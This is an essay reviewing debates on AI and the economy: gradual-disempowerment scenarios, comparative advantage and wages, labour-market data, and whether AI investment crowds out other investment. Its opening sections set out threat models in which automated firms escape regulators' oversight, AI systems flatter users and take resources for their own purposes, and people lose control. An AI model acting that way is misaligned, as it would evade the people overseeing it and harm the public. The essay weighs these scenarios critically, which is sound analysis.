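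The economist Robert Murphy replied in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) that the two companies would need iron ore. If people own the ore, the robots cannot multiply without their permission. This is a good answer to the fear that a loop could escape human control by accident. It is weaker if the mine's owner is happy to sell, since an owner paid a high price has little reason to ask what the steel is for.

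In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario that does not depend on such an accident. Technology firms start selling a "management assistant", a program that studies a company's cash flow and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can supervise their staff and even settle conflicts, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind.

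The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another because they can agree deals faster. Robot factories soon let them build almost anything without outside suppliers. Critch calls the resulting network the production web. One member develops a program that can do engineering work, including improving the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers with machines, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

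Customers are delighted because everything is cheap. The low prices also make it nearly impossible to sue the companies, since American competition law focuses on harm to consumers. When human-run banks become too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to follow what is happening. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving the public or merely keeping it content.

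By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer have to keep anyone happy. They use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which machines can do without, and people die out.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, firms automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. The ending stays the same, so he blames competition to produce more and doubts that fixing or closing any single company would be enough. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going when one member wanders off.

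The story shows that the outcome is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Its ending also depends on the companies' real goals emerging from their software's opaque training process, without anyone choosing them. If the software did what shareholders wanted, a fully automated company could trade just as quickly and still pay its profits to people.

### Why no AI has to be hostile

Kulveit and colleagues make a bolder claim than the one in Critch's story. They think people could lose their influence even if every AI system followed its designers' intentions. Mowshowitz stresses that the AI systems would not have to rebel, misunderstand their instructions or work together. For example, a firm could ask its software for higher profits and get them, while its competitors did the same. The harm would come from the combined effect of all these decisions on wages, prices and investment.

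The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Cowen thinks AI systems in China and America are unlikely to conspire with each other, and he expects checks and balances to last. Mowshowitz replies that the argument never relied on a conspiracy. People would have to agree to limit what they hand over to machines, and rivalry among machines would make that harder. He also suggests that checks and balances among AI systems need not protect people, just as those among humans do not protect monkeys.

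Mowshowitz also expects many people to set up AI systems that act for themselves, outside any owner's direct control, because independent systems would get more done. He thinks Cowen missed this assumption. It is conjecture, and it combines the decision to stop supervising an AI system with the decision to give up its earnings. A firm can let software run its business unsupervised and still keep the profits. Competition gives firms a reason to stop supervising the software, but much less reason to give away what it earns.

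### From a smaller share to real poverty

The long-run worry covers two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs, although the economy as a whole is rich.

Duvenaud expects the early years to be pleasant, with most goods and services becoming better and much cheaper. People might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling. He expects trouble when some basic resource, perhaps land or power, becomes scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it.

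People could spend more each year and still end up with much less land. Suppose they start with 95 per cent of all spending, and their spending grows by 2 per cent a year. The other 5 per cent is spent on expanding the machine economy, and that spending grows by 20 per cent a year. After 30 years people spend about 80 per cent more, but their share of the total has fallen to 13 per cent. If the supply of land is fixed and both groups spend the same fraction of their budgets on it, people's share of the land also falls from 95 to 13 per cent. They may then have too little land to grow their food, even if they have far better medicine and computers.

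The growth rates are invented, and the result depends on the gap between them staying this wide for decades. Whether wages could fall below the cost of living is a separate question of wage theory.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how necessities could also become hard to get if the supply chains behind them decayed. A medicine factory with fixed costs of $100 million a year has to charge ten million customers $10 each to cover them. With only one million customers left, it has to charge $100 each or close. If its engineers and suppliers have moved to the machine economy, reopening it would be difficult even if customers had the money. Today's memory-chip shortage, which Krugman says is hurting carmakers, is a mild case of suppliers favouring a richer customer. But carmakers can still expect chip makers to expand, and nothing so far suggests that whole supply chains for human goods are decaying.

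In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud adds a moral danger. An acre that supports a few dozen people might also provide enough power to simulate millions of digital minds. He imagines that the rest of society could come to see those people as selfish for keeping the land, and that governments would then be less willing to protect their property. Nothing like this has happened, and the scenario assumes that many people would regard the digital minds as more deserving than their neighbours.

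He compares future owners to the English aristocracy, which held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but largely missed out on the new wealth. He believes aristocrats even became a little poorer in absolute terms. Owning the main assets of one age therefore does not guarantee a share of the next age's wealth. But the new wealth went to other people, and many aristocrats remained comfortable, so the example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

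Duvenaud estimates a 70–80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, a figure that also covers faster disasters. He thinks the most likely future is that people become partly disempowered and then lose control of AI more suddenly. He says he has no "slam-dunk story" about whether people would keep a small income from their property forever, and that they plausibly might.

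### Would owners and voters allow it?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, raises the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that people could lose their wages without humans as a whole losing income, because if machines earn no wages, everything they produce becomes income for their owners, who are people. An owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it and still collect the profits. Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality, with a few people becoming very powerful, rather than a loss of power by everyone.

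Davidson also asks how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the largest AI companies would lose control. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would hear about the danger in advance. They are few enough to negotiate, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He adds that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond.

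Davidson's alternative would be little comfort to most people. A former driver who owns no shares would be no better off just because the machines' owners were human. How many people were in his position would depend on how widely ownership was spread.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the institutions which could stop the process would be weakening at the same time. Voters might ask the state to tax machines and support the unemployed, but companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Looser rules would then make those companies richer still. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it did not need. Duvenaud describes the protection people have had until now: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Any firm or country that held back alone would risk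 falling behind the others.

Parts of this reply describe the present, since companies already lobby for favourable rules and governments already compete for AI investment. The claim that these pressures will build on one another until nobody can reverse them is conjecture. Institutions can also reinforce one another in people's favour. People start out with nearly all the wealth and all the votes, and they could use each to defend the other. Kulveit and colleagues explain how a decline could reinforce itself better than why people would let it begin.

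Formal ownership might not be enough to keep control, however. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King does not set the taxes or decide how to spend them. Duvenaud uses the decline of monarchy to suggest that future owners could keep their titles and lose their power. But Charles I fought a civil war before Parliament executed him, and Louis XVI died in a revolution. If that is the right comparison, owners would notice they were losing power and resist.

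Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their products. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies stop paying to make their systems honest. People come to accept that AI systems may sometimes use resources for their own purposes. Those who object start fewer AI companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. Nobody seizes power, and voters and owners allow the change because their own views have shifted too. The AI systems in this scenario are neither fully honest nor fully loyal to their users. Davidson thinks such a halfway state might not last, since people could use AI to improve AI.

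## The view that people keep their place in the economy

Most of these scenarios begin with people losing their wages because machines do the work better or for less. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but he thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not guaranteed.

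### Why a better machine might leave work for people

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than another producer would. Smith's example, from an economics textbook, is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. Typing would take time away from his deals, so he pays the secretary to do it.

Computing power is to AI what time is to the venture capitalist. Smith imagines an amount of computing that could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, society gets $2,200. If they swap, society gets $1,000 plus whatever little the doctor can produce as an engineer.

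That determines who should do which job. To work out what the doctor earns, we also need to know how much each can do in an hour, as in this invented example.

| Output in one hour | Circuit designs | Medical consultations |
|---|---|---|
| AI on one server | 100 | 10 |
| A person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is a hundred times better than a person at design and five times better at medicine. If a design sells for $50, a server running the AI earns $5,000 an hour from design work. A human doctor sees two patients an hour and the server could see ten, so its owner will switch it to medicine only if a consultation sells for at least $500. As long as human doctors cannot see every patient willing to pay that much, servers treat the rest and the price stays at $500. The doctor then earns $1,000 an hour, a fifth of what the server could earn from design, because she sees a fifth as many patients as it could.

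Now suppose companies build so many servers that the price of a design falls to $1. The server then earns only $100 an hour from design, so its owner will accept $10 for a consultation, and the doctor's pay drops to $20 an hour. She is as good a doctor as before and the AI is no better at medicine, but her high wage depended on computing staying scarce relative to its best uses.

In both cases an hour of her work buys 20 designs, so she can still buy as much of what machines make. But she can buy less of everything that did not get cheaper, and whether she could still live on her wage would depend on the price of food, energy and land.

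### Will computing stay scarce?

Technologists often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap computing will become. He replies that his argument holds no matter how abundant computing gets, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the cost of diverting AI from its best uses keeps rising. If income per person reached $10 million, he says, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

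This reply fails to distinguish the value of all computing from the value of one more server. If the number of servers grows a thousandfold and spending on them grows a hundredfold, each server earns 90 per cent less, and in the example the doctor's wage also falls by 90 per cent. Something similar has already happened with ordinary computers. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers are now everywhere, but that rapid price declines have been the main influence on their share of national income.

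Competition also pushes down what servers can earn. A server that earns $5,000 an hour brings in about $44 million a year. If it costs much less than that to own and run, firms will keep adding servers until the earnings fall towards the cost. The price of computing will therefore stay high only if servers remain expensive to own and run.

Smith has some reason to think that computing will stay scarce. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little. He infers that the obstacles to producing more computing power are mostly specific to chips, so AI companies could not remove them simply by buying up the energy that people need. But computing became vastly cheaper during the decades when chip factories became more expensive, because each factory's output grew faster than its cost. Smith now adds that legal limits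 on data centres could also keep computing scarce.

He also takes the example of horses seriously. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once motor vehicles arrived, city land and the time of the people who looked after horses were worth more in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same comparison, adding that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one or pay above a given level.

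Smith also recommends a model by the economists Korinek and Suh that is more pessimistic than his essay. In the model, skilled workers crowd into the few tasks that AI cannot yet do. When machines take over the last of these tasks, wages collapse, though not to zero, because production no longer requires human labour and people are poor substitutes for machines.

The changes could also come too fast for people to adapt. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine but becoming too valuable elsewhere to use on patients ten years later, when the medical schools have already closed.

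### When buyers want a person

Some jobs might survive even if computing cost almost nothing, because customers would not accept a machine. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, made this case in *What will be scarce?* in April 2026. He calls such work the relational sector, which includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance. He begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credits handwritten notes on cups and comfortable seats with keeping customers in the cafés for longer.

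Imas expects the relational sector to grow because machine-made goods would become cheap. For example, a household might spend $35,000 a year on machine-made goods and $15,000 on services from people. If the goods became 90 per cent cheaper, the household could buy the same amount for $3,500. If it spent all the savings on services, their share of its budget would rise from 30 to 93 per cent.

Farming went through a similar change. It employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today, although Americans eat at least as much as they did then. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Richer people want different things, many of which involve other people. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent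 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

Imas has also run experiments on what buyers value. In one, with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, would be unable to buy it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent, but that of an AI-generated print by only 21 per cent. Buyers seemed to feel that AI art could always be reproduced.

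The experiments suggest that a machine-made object is less satisfying to own exclusively. They don't show whether a patient would pay extra for a human nurse. The relational sector employs nearly 50 million Americans, roughly three in ten workers, but many customers hire people for this work today because no machine can do it. We don't know how many would still insist on a person if they had a choice.

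Philip Trammell, an economist whose earlier essay Imas discusses, gave the best reply in a comment. The rich have long spent more than the poor on things like live performers. People today are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers, presumably because inventors kept giving them other things to buy. The household in the example might likewise spend its $31,500 of savings on some machine-made product that does not exist yet. The spending of today's rich shows what people buy when their income rises and the range of goods stays the same, but AI would extend that range.

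Imas concedes that workers' share of national income may fall, and claims only that the relational sector would remain a substantial part of the economy. He is more worried about developing countries that depend on exporting goods to rich ones. Even in rich countries, the sector would need customers with money, and displaced workers would have less to spend on restaurants and therapists.

### The slowest task sets the pace

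Another argument relies on tasks that machines cannot yet do well. Imagine a scientist who needs 60 hours of analysis and 40 hours of laboratory work to complete a study. If AI does the analysis instantly and almost for free, she can complete two and a half studies in 100 hours instead of one. She cannot go faster than that even if the AI gets better at analysis, because each study still needs 40 hours of laboratory work.

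Her time in the laboratory is now worth more. If a study sells for $10,000, her earnings rise from $100 to $250 an hour. More studies may push the price down, but she still earns more than before as long as it stays above $4,000. If a cheap robot becomes able to do the laboratory work as well, her advantage disappears.

Economists call the slow task a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the idea to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They assume that every task is essential and more of one can only partly make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and they set it below 1. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, total output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The scientist's case corresponds to s = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, so output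 is multiplied by 2.5.

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so with σ = 0.5 even infinite productivity in writing software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case where mental work worth a third of GDP becomes infinitely productive. Output then rises by 18 per cent if σ is 0.3, their preferred value, rises by 50 per cent if it is 0.5, and more than triples if it is 0.75. The argument for slow change therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can only estimate.

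Jones and Tonetti's account of the past is the best evidence that people can keep a large share of income while machines take over most tasks. They estimate that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Over the same period, the share of income going to owners of capital rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. In 2023, people did about a fifth of the tasks and received 58 per cent of the income. The income shares are official statistics, but Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic".

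The main reply to the argument is that engineers remove bottlenecks one after another, and the same history supports it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had improved as they did but taken on no new tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies the same reasoning to the future, arguing that automating the final tasks would remove the final bottlenecks.

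In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the division of income between workers and owners of capital in the very long run depends on how many tasks machines can eventually do. If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, workers eventually receive almost all income, because their work is the only thing still scarce. If machines can do every task, owners of capital receive all of it. In an intermediate case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and workers keep almost two thirds of income.

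If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth looks almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. But if every industry's machines improve as quickly as the computer industry's have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and, with full automation, explodes before 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier. Earlier automation would give people much less time to benefit from being the bottleneck.

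How workers in a single occupation fare depends on whether AI can do the whole job. Jones notes that in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Jones expects Uber drivers to fare worse because AI can automate everything they do.

### Hands-on work as the bottleneck

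In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that physical work will limit the gains from AI. They distinguish tasks that people can do remotely from physical tasks, which need a person or machine on the spot and include surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labour. AI can write a better lesson plan, but someone still has to teach the class, so each further improvement in the plan helps less. They call this effect intelligence saturation.

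As AI takes over remote work, people move into hands-on jobs. Competition for those jobs lowers wages, while the extra output that AI makes possible raises them. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, the effect of extra output is stronger at first and the effect of competition is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall. Marinescu thinks wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, however, wages in the simulation rise throughout the transition and then level off.

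These results assume that robots improve much more slowly than software. Capable robots would compete for the hands-on jobs too, and the people who had moved into those jobs would have no obvious jobs to move to next.

Kording and Marinescu recommend investing in physical equipment, which makes hands-on workers more productive and supports their wages. If data centres crowd out investment in other firms' machinery, workers will in the long run have less equipment in the jobs where they will need it most.

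### What has happened to jobs so far

Current data are more relevant to the weak-link argument than to Smith's, because AI cannot yet do everything. If AI mainly speeds up parts of jobs, workers in the most exposed occupations could keep their jobs and earn more. If it replaces whole jobs, employers should want fewer workers in those occupations.

The clearest signs of weaker demand are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does the work instead of helping someone do it. By June 2026, employment of this age group in the most exposed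 jobs was about 11 per cent below its level in November 2022, according to Stanford figures in Dagens PS's *Lista*.

European companies are advertising fewer AI-exposed jobs for experienced people too. The insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory compared occupations within the same sector, and IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reported their results in late November. By the third quarter of 2026, vacancies in France had grown 12.4 per cent less since ChatGPT's launch for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI. The gap was 10.8 per cent in Germany and 10.2 per cent in Sweden. This is compatible with stable employment among experienced Americans, because companies can reduce hiring without lay-offs by not replacing people who leave. Coface and the observatory say their results do not prove that AI is the cause.

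Studies differ on whether pay has suffered. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, found that growth in real wages fell by 6.7 per cent in the occupations that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes mainly in employment rather than pay. The findings may differ partly because Edlich and Slok studied whole occupations, where results for older workers can hide losses among the young.

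Broader measures are less alarming. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis dated 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In an OECD survey reported in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), employers that used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. But this may be because growing firms are quicker to buy AI.

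Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced American lay-offs that employers blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) also reports that monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. Swings this large probably reflect when companies make announcements, and what they choose to blame, more than the steady effect of AI.

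A RAND dissertation, *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), offers some support for the weak-link argument but also a reason for caution about Imas's view. Between 2005 and 2023, employment grew faster in American occupations with more exposure to AI, especially those that involve analysing information. But among occupations that involve influencing or assisting people, greater exposure went with slower growth in jobs and pay. Dealing with people therefore did not guarantee protection, although most of the period came before modern chatbots.

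The dissertation also includes interviews about medical coders, who turn hospital records into billing codes. AI now codes many of the simpler cases, which raises demand for expert coders to handle the rest. New coders used to learn on those simpler cases, so hospitals may need more experts just as they lose their usual way of training them.

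## Has AI investment displaced housing, factories and other investment?

People who do hands-on work can earn more when they have good buildings and machines, so it matters whether data centres are taking money away from other investment. In the United States, spending on data centres has risen sharply since 2023, while most other investment has grown more slowly than the economy. It is much harder to tell how far the rise in data-centre spending caused the slow growth in other investment.

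### Construction since 2023

Krugman opened his October post on crowding out with a chart by the financier Steve Rattner comparing construction spending in December 2023 and July 2026. At an annual rate, spending on data-centre buildings rose by $51 billion between those months, while spending on all other private construction fell by $120 billion. The Hungarian financial site Portfolio repeated the calculation with newer US Census Bureau figures and got a rise of $55 billion and a fall of $100 billion. By August the rise had reached $60.7 billion and the fall had narrowed to $89 billion.

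Other construction had therefore fallen by about $28 billion more than data-centre construction had risen. AI companies spend far more on equipment than on buildings, and that spending may have reduced other construction too. But the gap could also have causes unrelated to AI.

New housing accounts for only part of the decline in other construction. IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* cites an analysis by the news service Stateline, which found that spending on new houses and apartments had fallen by $29 billion since 2024, while data-centre construction had grown by $48 billion, to $85 billion a year. The article also quotes a September social-media post by Adam Shapiro, a vice president at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, who wrote that investment was shifting "away from residential investment and towards computers", though the quoted sentence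 doesn't give a cause. Stateline's and Portfolio's figures cover slightly different periods, but if they are comparable, about two thirds of the decline came from construction other than new homes, including factories, offices and home improvements.

Spending on factory construction was likely to fall even without data centres. In August 2022 Joe Biden signed two laws with large subsidies for making chips and clean-energy equipment, and companies began many new factories. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites a Census Bureau estimate that builders of very large projects typically spend half of the money in the first year and 90 per cent by the end of the second. A factory begun in early 2023 would therefore have added a lot to construction spending in December 2023, when Rattner's comparison starts, and very little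 by 2025. Total spending would have dropped unless companies kept starting new factories at the same rate.

### Equipment, software and the 1990s

In a second comparison, which includes equipment, Krugman divided private investment into technology (information-processing equipment and software) and everything else, including housing, and measured both as shares of GDP. In Portfolio's version, technology investment rose by about 1 percentage point between the second quarter of 2023 and mid-2026, and other investment fell by about 0.85 points.

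The technology category also includes office laptops and business software. To isolate data centres, Brandsaas and colleagues at the Federal Reserve extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributed only the spending above that trend to data centres. They then used developers' plans to forecast that investment in data centres, including buildings, would rise from $60 billion a year in late 2024 to $370 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026. That increase is about 1 per cent of GDP, so data centres could plausibly explain most of the rise in Krugman's chart.

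Spending on other investment can rise even as its share of GDP falls. If that share fell from 13.5 to 12.65 per cent while GDP grew by 17 per cent in dollars, the spending would still rise by nearly 10 per cent, although inflation might cancel most of the gain.

Quarterly data for 2025 also suggest that other investment stagnated more than it collapsed. Inflation-adjusted private fixed investment grew at annual rates of 7.1, 4.4 and 1 per cent in the first three quarters. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculated that computers, software and related equipment contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points of that growth. Other investment subtracted 0.1 to 0.5 points each quarter, with housing and commercial buildings both declining. If technology investment immediately displaced other investment dollar for dollar, that other investment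 should have done far worse in the first quarter than in the third. It did only slightly worse, though three quarters are too few to rule out a slower effect.

In the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment grew alongside technology investment. Portfolio calculates that between early 1995 and the end of 1999, technology investment rose by 0.9 per cent of GDP and other investment by 1.2 per cent. Krugman mainly credits money from abroad. The federal budget probably helped at least as much. It moved from a deficit of about 2 per cent of GDP in 1995 to a surplus of more than 1 per cent in 1999, so the government stopped competing with companies for savings.

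Investment is also rising faster than it did in the housing and telecoms booms. Torsten Slok of Apollo estimates in Asianet Newsable's *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy* that AI investment is growing by 0.85 per cent of GDP each year, compared with about 0.5 per cent at the peak of the housing boom and 0.15 per cent in the telecoms boom. Savers and suppliers have less time to respond when spending rises this quickly. Slok's term "Dutch disease" comes from the Netherlands, where a boom following the discovery of natural gas drew resources away from manufacturers.

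### Why the total has to add up

Krugman's appeal to foreign money relies on the identity between investment and saving, which follows from the way statisticians measure GDP. People, firms and governments buy a country's output for consumption, investment and public services, and foreigners buy some of it as exports. Some of the spending goes on imports, so GDP equals consumption plus investment plus government purchases plus exports minus imports. GDP is also the country's income, leaving aside smaller items such as earnings from abroad. Whatever income people have left after taxes and consumption is private saving, and whatever tax revenue the government has left after its purchases is government saving. Rearranging the terms gives:

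investment = private saving + government saving + (imports − exports)

A country that imports more than it exports has to borrow from foreigners or sell them assets to cover the difference, so the last term equals the net inflow of money from abroad.

If AI investment grows and none of the three terms on the right changes, other investment has to shrink. But we can't tell from the identity which change came first. If companies stopped building factories because their subsidies had ended, the savings that used to fund factories could fund data centres instead. A chart of the two shares would then look much like Krugman's, even though data centres had not displaced other investment.

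Importing equipment reduces the need to divert money from other American investment. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. Other investment need not change, because someone abroad now holds an extra $100 of American assets. If imports make up 75 per cent of data-centre investment, as Furman estimates, a boom worth 1 per cent of GDP brings in foreign money worth 0.75 per cent of GDP. Only the remaining 0.25 per cent has to come from American savings or from other projects.

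Krugman sees no surge of foreign money in the balance of payments. If he is right, other imports must have fallen, or exports risen, by nearly as much as chip imports grew. Investment would be lower if manufacturers had stopped importing machinery, but not if Americans had bought fewer foreign consumer goods because of tariffs. Trade statistics separate the two kinds of goods, so they could show which imports fell, but tariffs rather than AI investment might have caused either drop.

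### How much growth comes from AI

Wachter and Wachter, citing the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 per cent growth in US GDP in the year to the end of 2025, or a little over 0.4 percentage points. They add that companies' investment in equipment would have shrunk without it. A CBS News claim that AI spending made up 20 per cent of GDP probably confuses GDP with GDP growth. It cannot be right, because all private fixed investment in the United States is only about 17.5 per cent of GDP.

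Other estimates vary with what they include. In an August 2025 article republished by Hindustan Times, The Economist attributed about a sixth of the previous year's growth to computers, communications equipment and data centres. It also cited an estimate of 40 per cent, which also included software and electricity grid upgrades. DePillis (2025), in *AI investment boom is boosting the real economy alongside stock markets*, attributed a quarter of growth to software and computer equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the contribution shrank when they subtracted imported hardware.

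None of these estimates measures how much slower the economy would have grown without AI, because the workers might otherwise have been employed elsewhere. AI's measured contribution to growth could therefore be large whether it displaced an equal amount of other activity or none at all.

### Did AI raise interest rates?

AI can displace other investment by competing for savings only if it raises interest rates. When Krugman (2026) first proposed that AI was raising rates, in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds*, he called it his "best guess" and admitted to some doubts. A week later, he concluded that AI was probably the largest cause of the increase.

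Research on government deficits gives a rough idea of how much AI investment could raise interest rates, since a company that borrows for a data centre draws on the same savings as a government. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) cites a survey of earlier studies, which found that a lasting increase in the deficit of 1 per cent of GDP raises long-term interest rates, after inflation, by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. An influential older study put the effect at about 0.25 points. By the older study's estimate, an AI boom worth 1 per cent of GDP would explain at most a fifth of the rise in mortgage rates from about 6 to almost 7.3 per cent. If investors expect AI spending to average 3.6 per cent of GDP, as Van Nieuwerburgh projects, that estimate implies a rise of 0.9 points, while the survey's range implies less than 0.25. Funding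 from abroad and from companies' own profits would reduce the effect.

Wachter and Wachter's model gives a result in the middle of this range, with the safe interest rate rising by about half a percentage point. They infer from investment plans that firms expect productivity in the AI sector to rise about 2.7-fold, possibly followed by further jumps of the same size. People who expect to be richer spend more now and save less, which raises interest rates. But the future also becomes more uncertain, so people want more safe assets, which pushes the safe rate partway back down.

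Even a half-point rise in interest rates could matter a lot for housing. In the standard production function that Wachter and Wachter use, the capital that firms want is proportional to (1/u) raised to the power 1/(1 − α), where u is the user cost of capital and α is capital's share of income. Suppose α is one third and the interest rate rises from 5 to 5.5 per cent. The desired stock of housing, if it loses 2 per cent of its value a year, then falls by about 10 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a machine that loses 12 per cent a year. The stock of houses would take many years to shrink that much, but builders could cut new construction sharply within a year or two. Wachter and Wachter do not estimate this displacement, and their model of investment rules it out by assuming that investors around the world will supply any amount of money at a fixed return.

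Christensen and Rudebusch tested whether news about AI had raised the natural rate of interest, which is the short-term rate, after inflation, that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded. Most estimates put this rate about 1 percentage point higher than in 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four market-based estimates during three-day windows around 26 releases of leading AI models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows, whereas much of the increase should have occurred then if AI news explained it. Windows around 52 pieces of federal budget news accounted for about a fifth of the increase.

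The natural rate also rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, before the largest firms sharply increased their spending. This is good evidence that AI did not cause the rise in interest rates in the early 2020s. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the data end in September 2025, a year before the jump Krugman wants to explain. A new chatbot also shows investors what AI can do, but not how much its makers plan to borrow. Companies usually reveal that in earnings calls, which the test left out.

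If companies were selling so many bonds that they pushed up interest rates, their own borrowing rates should rise relative to the government's. Conversable Economist's *Is US Government Debt Getting Riskier* (2026) summarises a paper in which the finance economist Hanno Lustig argues that investors have come to see government debt as riskier. In autumn 2025, Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson could borrow for long periods at lower rates than the US government, which is hard to explain if corporate borrowing was the main pressure on interest rates at the time.

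A year later, riskier companies' borrowing costs had risen relative to those of safer ones, according to the economist Tiffany Wilding, quoted in Business Today's *US AI boom raises crowding out fears*. She calls the shift in investment "consistent with crowding out". The wider gap fits Krugman's account better, but lenders also charge riskier companies more when they fear a recession.

### The squeeze that comes through the Federal Reserve

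AI can also raise interest rates by raising prices. The Fed increased its main rate by a quarter of a point in September 2026, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, and investors expect another increase in December. Inflation was 3.6 per cent in September, above the Fed's 2 per cent target. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, attributes part of this inflation to data centres, according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. He expects the pressure to ease as chip makers expand and AI makes firms more productive. *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that smartphone prices rose at a record pace in October.

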